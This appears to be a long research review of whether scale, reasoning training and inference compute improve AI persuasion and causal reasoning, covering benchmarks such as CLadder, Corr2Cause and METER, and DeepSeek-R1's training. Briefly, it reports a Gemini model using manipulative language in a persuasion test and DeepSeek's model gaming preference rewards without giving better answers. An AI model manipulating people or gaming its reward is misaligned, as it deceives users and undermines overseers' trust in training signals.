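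These results bear on whether persuasion and reasoning are separate abilities. Factual accuracy isn't the same as reasoning, but both depend on being correct, and persuasion evidently doesn't. Accuracy and persuasiveness both rose with scale among models with identical post-training. But between the two versions of GPT-4o, persuasiveness rose while accuracy fell, so post-training can move them in opposite directions.

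### Whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive

There is little evidence on whether reasoning-trained models are more persuasive, and most of it is indirect. They might be, since they could use their thinking time to plan an argument or anticipate objections. The clearest test would be to randomly assign people to the same model with its thinking switched on or off, but no large published experiment appears to have done this.

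The 2025 conversation study doesn't settle the question, because it wasn't designed to compare reasoning-trained models with others. OpenAI built GPT-4.5, its larger model in the study, with more pre-training. OpenAI (2025) contrasts GPT-4.5 with its reasoning models in the system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, and says the training methods were similar to those for GPT-4o.

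Developers' own persuasion tests allow rough comparisons between models with and without reasoning training. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which covers one of the first reasoning-trained models, includes a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters judge how persuasive the replies are, and a model's score is the probability that its reply is rated more persuasive than a randomly selected human reply. OpenAI reports scores of about 80 to 90% for GPT-4o and for the reasoning-trained models o1, o1-preview and o1-mini. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques*, the company later placed o3-mini, another reasoning-trained model, in the same range.

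Reasoning training coincided with improvement on tasks other than persuasion. In the o1 document, OpenAI reports a significant gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview on a test of nuclear knowledge. It describes o1's arguments as about as persuasive as human-written ones and no better than those of top human writers.

The Reddit test is too coarse to show that reasoning makes no difference, though. Two models in the same range could be as much as ten points apart. The test compares models with ordinary forum users, so a model that already beats most of them has little room to improve its score. Raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their opinions. o1 and GPT-4o may also differ in more than reasoning training.

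Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test that measured changes in opinion among 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured opinions before and after, as well as willingness to sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

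Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 out of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also used manipulative language more often, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

This looks like the pattern of rising technical ability and flat persuasion, but the sample was small. Assuming that half of the 421 people talked with each model and that changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±3.8 pp. The test could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. It also compares two generations of model, so it does not isolate the effect of thinking.

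Some evidence suggests that a model can persuade well without much thinking time. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in their 2026 contests between AI and human experts, the AI replied in under a second, which left little time for long hidden reasoning. It was still more persuasive on average than every group of humans it faced. The same models might have done better with longer to think.

### Thinking on and off, with AI listeners

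In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) turned thinking on and off in the same models, but the listeners were other language models. In one set of tests, the listener first answered a multiple-choice knowledge question correctly, and the persuader then argued for a particular wrong answer. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the listener switched to that answer.

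When the listener saw only the final message, thinking lowered the average persuasion rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have introduced conflicting content into the messages. That would make sense here, because a model that works through the question may discover that it is arguing for the wrong answer. Political positions have no agreed correct answer, so the problem may be less severe there, but thinking also had inconsistent effects in the team's tests on matters of opinion.

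When the persuader sent its thinking along with the message, persuasion rates on the knowledge questions rose by about 21 percentage points on average. To find out why, the team replaced the thinking with other material, most of it the same length.

| Material sent with the message | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
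| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4 |

Padding produced about four fifths of the gain from real thinking, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than either. The low result for another model's thinking shows that content still mattered somewhat. But random tokens can persuade this listener, which makes it a poor stand-in for a person, so the 21-point gain is little evidence of how people would respond.

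Zhao and colleagues also ranked the models by mathematical ability. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but a model's ability had much less effect on how well it persuaded others. This is similar to the gap between reasoning and persuasion in human studies, though the same reservation about AI listeners applies.

### What extra computation would have to achieve

Reasoning could help a persuader work out what the listener believes and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) examines this skill in a task where the persuader may have to ask questions to find out what the listener knows and values. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that responded rationally, and human persuaders did better than language models when its beliefs and preferences were hidden. In the second, the listeners were people who were given preferences to act on.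 The paper concludes that language models persuade without this kind of planning. Together with the small gains from personalisation, this suggests that the persuasiveness of current models does not come mainly from reasoning about the individual listener.

Additional inference compute can increase persuasion when a reward model chooses among several drafts. Drafting at least 12 replies takes at least 12 times as much computation as writing one, and choosing among them this way raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points on open models. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of human conversations to predict which replies would persuade. A model that only reasons for longer has no such predictor, and standard reasoning training doesn't provide one because political arguments have no checkable answers.

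Developers could also train the model itself by using predicted persuasiveness as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar earlier attempt, in which the reward combined persuasion with emotion, politeness, coherence and avoidance of repetition. Such training would resemble reasoning training more closely than anything in the 2025 conversation study, where the reward model only chose among finished replies.

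## Causal-inference tests with known answers

Unlike political arguments, many questions about cause and effect have known correct answers. If a question states which variables affect which, and how often each outcome occurs, a computer can calculate the answer, so researchers can generate thousands of such questions. Models' scores on them have risen sharply since 2023. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise comes from better causal reasoning, because a model can also learn patterns in the way the program writes the questions.

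### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe group and 20% of the mild group.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

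Treated patients recover more often than untreated patients in both severity groups. Overall they recover less often, because 80% of them were severely ill to begin with, compared with 20% of the untreated patients. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery that distorts the overall comparison between treated and untreated patients.

To find the effect of the drug, we need to compare the recovery rate if everyone took it with the rate if no one did. The adjustment formula gives both:

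P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here Y is recovery, X is treatment, z is severity, and do(X) means setting the treatment for all patients instead of letting doctors choose as usual. The formula weights each severity group's recovery rate by the group's share of all patients, whereas the raw comparison weights it by the group's share of the treated or untreated patients.

- If everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%.
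- If no one takes it: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%.

The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 points, although the raw recovery rate is 14 points lower with the drug than without it. The 10-point estimate is correct only if nothing besides severity affects both treatment and recovery.

CLadder, which Jin (2024) presents in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, is a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions of this kind, first released in 2023. A program draws up a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, puts them into words and calculates the answer. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder, which the hospital example can also illustrate:

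- Association: do treated patients recover more often than untreated ones? No, 58% against 72%.
- Intervention: would giving everyone the drug raise the recovery rate? Yes, from 60% to 70%.
- Counterfactual: would the treated patients have recovered less often without the drug? Yes. Since 80% of them were severe, their rate would have been 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%, instead of 58%.

A model that relies on the raw comparison gets the last two wrong. But a model could answer the intervention question correctly by comparing only the rates for mild patients, 90% and 80%, without weighting the groups. The weights would affect the answer only if the drug helped one group and harmed the other.

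### CLadder scores since 2023

Random guessing on CLadder would score about 50%. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62.0% in the original study, or 70.4% with a prompt that led it through the steps of formal causal inference. In a later study that Vamosi cites, Yu and colleagues tested three reasoning-trained models on a random sample of 100 questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested a long series of models on them, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

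| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | Full set | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 with causal prompt, original study | Full set | 70.4 |
| o1 | 100 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 92.0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Full set | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,866 new | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 9,866 new | 93.5 |
| Three graduate students | 100 | 94.8 |

The results on 100 questions have a margin of error of about ±6 points. They may also depend on the mix of questions, since models score lower on the upper levels of the ladder. On the full set, Vamosi found that Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning-trained model, answered 93.8% of association questions correctly, 89.8% of intervention questions and 71.5% of counterfactual ones.

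Comparisons within Clarke and colleagues' set are safer. Without extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 71.0% for GPT-4 to 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 13 points over about three years. Switching on medium reasoning added 15 points for GPT-5.2, 13 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra inference compute in a single model therefore raised accuracy about as much as the whole series of new models did without it. OpenAI doesn't publish these models' sizes, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 (94.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol both come close to the graduate students' score, and the test can hardly distinguish between them any more.

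Vamosi also tested whether models could improve each other's answers by debating. One model answered a question, a second criticised the answer, and either could change its position over up to four rounds. Debate raised Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy to 89.4% and that of its opponent, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from 78.0% to 87.5%. Qwen3 was both the better reasoner and the more persuasive model in this test.

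Part of the explanation is that the DeepSeek model wrote 100 characters or fewer in 23% of its debate replies, sometimes just "yes" or "no", while Qwen3 almost never wrote replies that short. Similarly, weaker models in the static-message experiment were often less persuasive because they failed to produce a proper argument. The listeners in the debates were also language models, and they yielded more often to an opponent that claimed to be confident.

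### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could do on CLadder without causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of a question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "overall". The forest answered 86.8% of unseen questions correctly, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without reasoning.

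CLadder's program builds questions from fixed templates, which makes a shortcut possible. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains as many as seven probabilities. This is like comparing only the mild patients in the hospital.

Other questions involve a collider, which is a common effect of two causes. Suppose talent and effort both help people get into elite universities. Among the students who get in, talent and effort will tend to be negatively correlated, because the less talented ones needed more effort. The question is whether talent affects effort, and the right answer is always no. The program prints the size of the correlation but never uses it to determine the answer.

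Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably never seen CLadder, and the models scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 questions with answers, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which suggests they were learning something simple.

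CLadder has been public since 2023 and is widely copied online, so developers may have unintentionally trained newer models on it. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. Memorizing particular questions probably doesn't explain the high scores, because GPT-5.5 did equally well on new questions (94.7%) and on the four original sets (94.1% to 95.2%). But the new questions come from the same program and contain the same patterns, so they can't rule out that a model learned those patterns in training.

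Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions. Deleting the background conditions, the description of the causal diagram, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers argue that a model doing formal causal inference should have fallen to 50%.

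That standard seems too strict. If one recovery rate were missing from the hospital example, a sensible person would compare treated and untreated patients in the other severity group and guess correctly. The numbers never mattered in the collider questions. So good guessing could explain some of the remaining accuracy, though it doesn't as easily explain why deleting the diagram had very little effect.

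In a smaller test, the team deleted single tokens from questions for GPT-5.2. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%, with 100 attempts at each version. The model answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even with nothing deleted. These results appear to come from the model without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy on questions of this type from 75% to 99%, so it may also make the model less sensitive to small changes in wording.

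The results by question type don't fit an explanation based only on shortcuts.

| Question type | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 72.2 | 93.4 |

In a deterministic counterfactual, the outcome follows with certainty from the stated rules. The random forest did no better than chance on these questions, so the surface features it used can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 93.4%. On collider questions, the wording alone is enough to determine the answer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 30% of them. A model that had thoroughly learned the program's patterns should have done better. GPT-5.6 Sol could still have learned patterns too subtle for a random forest to detect.

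Clarke and colleagues also report that leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions from another group. They conclude that skill on CLadder doesn't generalise. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so if the leading models had been using the same shortcuts, these should have helped them there too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning both scored about 50%, which is also odd. The prompt required a one-word answer, and a problem with the prompt or with how models read the questions could also explain such similar scores, so the result needs replication.

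Models may also recall facts about the subject of a question instead of deriving the answer. For example, a model may know from its training text that smoking causes cancer and ignore the numbers in the question. To address this, CLadder includes questions with implausible causes and questions with invented words. In Vamosi's results, Qwen3-32B scored 85.0% on ordinary questions and 83.1% on nonsensical ones, so it hardly relied on facts about the real world. However, invented words don't remove the template patterns, which stay the same whatever the variables are called.

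CLadder scores are therefore weak evidence of how fast general causal reasoning has grown. The large gain from turning on a model's reasoning mode is more informative, because the same model, with the same exposure to CLadder, scored higher when it had more time to work.

### Working back from correlations to causes

A CLadder question describes the causal diagram. Corr2Cause, another test from Jin's thesis, instead gives the model a list of correlations and independences among variables named only by letters. The model has to infer what it can about the diagram from the list, then say whether a causal claim follows.

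Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. Assuming no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel out, the only possible diagram is A → B ← C, so the claim "A directly causes B" follows. Now suppose instead that A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Three diagrams fit this: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. The claim holds in only one of them, so it doesn't follow.

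About 85% of the claims in the test are invalid, so a model that rejected every claim would be about 85% accurate. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's accepted claims that are valid, and recall is the share of valid claims that the model accepts.

Jin tested seventeen models and found them close to random. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, later tried reasoning-trained models.

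| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.1 | 31.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 33.8 | 86.5 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 685 billion parameters | 53.3 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | 70.2 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, four separate prompts | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

The F1 score more than doubled from GPT-4 to o3-mini, but the prompts were different. GPT-4's result comes from the original benchmark study, while Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar told the reasoning-trained models to use a standard causal discovery algorithm and listed its steps. The two DeepSeek models had the same prompt, and the one with about ten times as many parameters scored 16 points higher. The smaller one is an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.3, though, so they differ in more than size.

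The last row shows the effect of splitting the algorithm into four prompts, with a program passing the result of each step to the next. This raised o3-mini's F1 score by 17.5 points without any change to the model, but it used about 11,000 tokens per question instead of 4,000.

Models have also scored well on Corr2Cause by using shortcuts. In the original study, a small language model, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 score of 94.7% after training on similar questions, but fell to 55.5% when the researchers paraphrased the test questions. A trained version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5% to 47.0% when they renamed the variables. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not train models this way, which makes such overfitting less likely, but they tested the reasoning-trained models only on the standard wording.

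In another chapter, Jin varied the wording, numbers and operations in mathematical problems. Larger models weren't consistently more robust to these changes, although the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did much better than the others.

### METER and the effect of model size

METER is more useful than either of these tests for measuring the effect of model size, because Li and colleagues ran it on five models from a single family, Qwen3. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples.

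| Model | Causal discovery (%) | Intervention (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.0 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

As models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 18 points on both intervention and counterfactual questions but stayed at about 87% on causal discovery, which only required finding a stated cause in a short passage. Whether reasoning improves with size therefore depends on how difficult the questions are.

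The plateau at 87% is not a limit of the test, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 93% and people scored 95.8%. A plateau in persuasiveness among one set of models may also be weak evidence of what other models can achieve.

Progress between generations of commercial models was modest. Accuracy on counterfactuals rose from 67.4% with GPT-4o to 72.1% with GPT-5, which closed a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o and people. The highest counterfactual score was 77.5%, from Gemini 3 Pro with worked examples in the prompt.

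METER also allows a fairly clean test of reasoning training, because Qwen3-Next comes in two versions with the same 80 billion parameters, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. The reasoning version scored 0.8 points higher on causal discovery, 2.4 higher on intervention and 6.1 higher on counterfactuals. Reasoning training, like size, helped most with the counterfactual questions, which were the hardest.

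The mistakes also differ by level. On causal discovery, the most common error for both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B was choosing a true statement from the passage that had no causal bearing on the question. On counterfactuals, half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors were claims that the passage didn't support.

To test whether Qwen3-4B was using the passage, Li and colleagues blocked the connections that carry information from the relevant evidence to the answer options. Blocking them in the first 24 layers cut accuracy on causal discovery from 82.7% to 57.9% but barely changed it on the two higher levels. The researchers conclude that the model answers harder questions mainly from the question itself and its background knowledge. If so, it is recalling or guessing plausible outcomes more than deriving them. However, some information could still have reached the options indirectly through the question,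 and the experiment covered only this one small model.

Some of METER's questions have doubtful answers. In one published example, Aimery of Cyprus may, according to the passage, have taken the title of king in the spring of 1196, because a letter from the pope already called him king that December. The letter is evidence about the date and can't have caused something that happened months earlier, yet the answer key gives it as the reason Aimery took the title.

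The counterfactual question on the same passage is what would have happened if the pope had called Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus". The official answer is that Aimery would have had to make greater concessions to the new Catholic archdiocese, but the passage doesn't contain enough information to confirm this. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, and human annotators edited and checked them. If many questions are like this one, the lower scores at the higher levels partly reflect disagreement about what is plausible.

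People scored 91% on counterfactuals, which suggests that most of the questions are clearer. But that score comes from only five students with a background in language processing, who answered questions on 100 passages.

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

In the hospital example, the adjusted figures are right only if severity is the sole common cause of treatment and recovery. CLadder questions rule out other common causes from the start. A medical researcher can't assume this and has to decide whether the evidence supports a causal claim before calculating anything.

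Corr2Cause tests a narrow version of this judgement. GPT-4's precision was 20.9%, meaning that about four out of five claims it accepted didn't follow from the evidence. o3-mini's precision was much higher, at 70.2%, but when Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar scored the four steps of their procedure separately, it did worst on the final judgement. Its F1 score was 1.00 for finding which variables are directly linked, 0.99 for finding colliders, 0.95 for working out the remaining directions, and 0.84 for deciding whether the claim holds in every diagram that fits. Some of the decline comes from earlier errors carrying over, but most of it occurs at the last step.

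The 2026 results on collider questions show a similar weakness. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the direction of treatment effects correctly 99.1% of the time, but it scored only 69.7% on the collider questions, which test whether a model recognises that a correlation among selected people is no evidence of an effect. The weakness varies across models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 94.5% on the same questions and GPT-5.2 scoring 58.6%. Some of the questions are phrased in the negative, such as "does talent not affect effort?", so a model could understand the problem and still mix up yes and no.

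Clarke and colleagues cite Geng and colleagues (2026) and Chang (2026), who argue that CLadder's uniform questions miss failures that appear in more natural causal judgements. Chang calls one such failure "rung collapse", in which a model answers a question about an intervention as if it were about an association. In the hospital example, the model would report that the drug is harmful because treated patients recover less often. Clarke and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that models' causal conclusions could change with the names of the variables, which should make no difference.

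### Training on causal simulators

Real data seldom provide answers to counterfactual questions, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without treatment. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids this problem by having language models write small artificial worlds as computer programs. Each program contains the causal rules linking its variables, so running it gives the answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. The model builds each program one variable at a time, because this produces working programs more reliably than writing a large one in a single step.

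Suppose a program gives each patient a hidden resilience of 0, 1 or 2, and a patient recovers if resilience plus drug (1 if taken, 0 if not) is at least 2. Someone took the drug and recovered. To find out what would have happened without it:

1. Infer the hidden values from the observation. The patient's resilience must have been 1 or 2.
2. Change the treatment by setting drug to 0.
3. Run the program again. With a resilience of 1 the patient doesn't recover, and with 2 the patient does.

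Both outcomes are possible here, and Astorga and colleagues accept either as correct, so their test doesn't require a model to notice that the evidence is inconclusive.

The researchers had a model attempt many such questions, then fine-tuned it on the solutions that led to correct answers. They started with programs of two variables and gradually went up to eight, which worked better than training only on the easiest or only on the hardest programs. Accuracy kept improving as they added questions, with no sign of levelling off in the range they tested.

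The table shows accuracy on two sets of new programs. In one set the variables had meaningless four-letter names, as in the training data, and in the other they were medical concepts. Scores are low partly because a model has to predict all the variables in the program, not just answer yes or no.

| Model | Meaningless names (%) | Medical concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
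| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

After training, the 3-billion-parameter model overtook an untrained model from the same family with more than twice as many parameters, and came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on meaningless names. It gained about half as much on medical concepts, where it remained far behind GPT-5.5 and also behind the untrained Qwen3-4B. Some of what it learned was evidently specific to the kind of program it was trained on. But it also improved on descriptions in ordinary language and on causal problems from other sources, so it learned more than a single format.

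Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much by learning from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5.

Targeted training can therefore improve either causal reasoning or persuasion in a small model without adding parameters. But feedback for causal reasoning is much easier to get, because a causal simulator can check new answers automatically, whereas the persuasion reward model depended on conversations with people.

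## Mathematics and general reasoning tests, and what reasoning training added

Progress on mathematics and science tests sped up in 2024, around when the first reasoning-trained models appeared. Larger models score higher on these tests, but in mathematics, reasoning training and longer working together have recently raised scores much more than size has. The gap is smaller on science questions.

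### Training on answers a computer can check

Researchers call reasoning training on checkable problems reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it does away with the need for human feedback. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually full account of it. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, and produced a reasoning model called R1-Zero as follows:

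1. The model receives a question and an instruction to write out its working before its final answer.
2. It answers the same question 16 times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the required format. For programming problems, it runs the model's code on test cases.
4. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16.
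5. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

The fourth step gives attempt *i* a score called its advantage, where r is the reward:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, ignoring the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

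Training grades only the final answer, so a correct answer reinforces every step in the attempt, including useless steps. Over many attempts, habits that occur more often in successful ones, such as checking a result, become more common.

DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 training steps with 512 graded attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. By comparison, the persuasion reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations.

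The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 difficult competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its written reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length late in training, length and accuracy jumped.

### Why longer working raises scores

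A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which takes about 74 billion arithmetic operations. A model that has to answer immediately can do very little computation between reading the question and answering. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it does thousands of times as much, and it can use its earlier results in later steps, as a person does with notes on paper.

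Longer reasoning also gives a model room to correct mistakes. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step solution correctly in 36% of attempts. If it corrects half of its mistakes, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the success rate rises to 60%. For a five-step solution, the same improvement raises the success rate from 77% to 88%. Checking should therefore help most on long problems, provided the model can detect its mistakes.

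A model can often check its own answer to a mathematics problem, for example by substituting a solution back into the equation. It has no comparable way, when preparing a political argument, to check whether the argument will convince a stranger.

### The same base model with and without reasoning training

R1-Zero's gain of 62 points probably overstates the effect of reasoning training. The base model had not learned to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to present an answer properly. Comparing two finished models built on the same base is fairer.

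The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 tests into a common scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Base model | ECI without reasoning training | ECI with reasoning training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (V3 and R1) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (Instruct and Thinking, July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

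The 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair, but both gains include the effect of more inference compute, because the reasoning-trained versions write much longer answers. Other post-training changes can also matter. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which still answered without writing out long reasoning, scored 137.1, which is 60% of the way from the original V3's score to R1's.

DeepSeek-AI's results at different stages of training show that progress in mathematics can depend little on making answers more appealing. R1-Zero had only reasoning training. R1, which the company trained separately from the same base model, also learned from examples of good writing and from reward models that predict which answers people prefer. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

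| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond, science (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 before its final round of training | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was almost as good as R1 at mathematics and better at science, but the judge seldom preferred its answers. The final round of training added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than 2 on AIME. This fits the capability-divergence hypothesis, since different training improved each skill. It is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the judge was a language model and chose between answers rather than changing its opinion.

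DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. When the rewards were used for more steps, the model tended to find ways of earning a high reward without giving better answers. The company names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to build. They are also hard to build for persuasion.

Reasoning training also works better on larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Performance followed a power law in the resources used for training. The larger models learned more from the same computation and the same number of problems, although this advantage tended to level off towards the top of the range. Adding the separate effects of size and reasoning training would therefore not give an accurate total.

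### Model families across sizes

Meta's Llama 3.1 family is a useful case for examining the effect of size without reasoning training. The last column gives each gain in ECI per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Model | ECI | Gain over the row above | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 115.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 125.5 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

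Size made a large difference between the two smaller models, more than reasoning training made to DeepSeek-V3. Between the two larger models, a nearly sixfold increase in size added only about half as much as reasoning training did. The curve appears to bend on a logarithmic axis, much like the log-logistic curve for static messages. The evidence for the bend is weak, because the smallest model's interval runs from 104 to 121 and the other two models' intervals overlap.

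The Qwen models show that training text matters as well. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.1% on MATH before post-training, compared with 57.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it did slightly worse on GPQA (45.9% against 48.0%). Qwen3-32B, from the next generation, scored 61.6% and 49.5%, roughly matching the 72-billion-parameter model with less than half the parameters. The developers had doubled the pre-training text and added a stage with more science, programming and reasoning material. In a comparison between generations, gains from better training text can therefore look like an effect of size or of reasoning training.

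Another complication is that the smaller Qwen3 models in METER, the causal reasoning test that compared sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned partly from larger ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the models up to 14 billion parameters learned to work with and without thinking by imitating the family's largest models. The Qwen Team found that this gave better results than reinforcement learning on the small models themselves. METER may therefore understate how much size matters when each model has to learn on its own.

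### Accuracy against thinking tokens

The easiest way to isolate the effect of inference compute is to take one trained model and change only the length of its reasoning. Asking the model to be brief may not shorten it much. *s1* (2025) tested a series of token limits in the prompt, and the model wrote between 7,100 and 8,300 tokens whatever the limit.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a technique for controlling how long a model reasons before it answers. To shorten the reasoning, the researchers insert the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, they block that marker and add the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. The paper reports that the accuracy of their model, s1-32B, rose as it received more inference compute.

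*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that accuracy rises steadily with inference compute and then levels off. It levels off early on easier tests, such as school word problems. The rise is steeper on AIME 2025, but extra compute eventually stops helping with problems that are too hard for the model.

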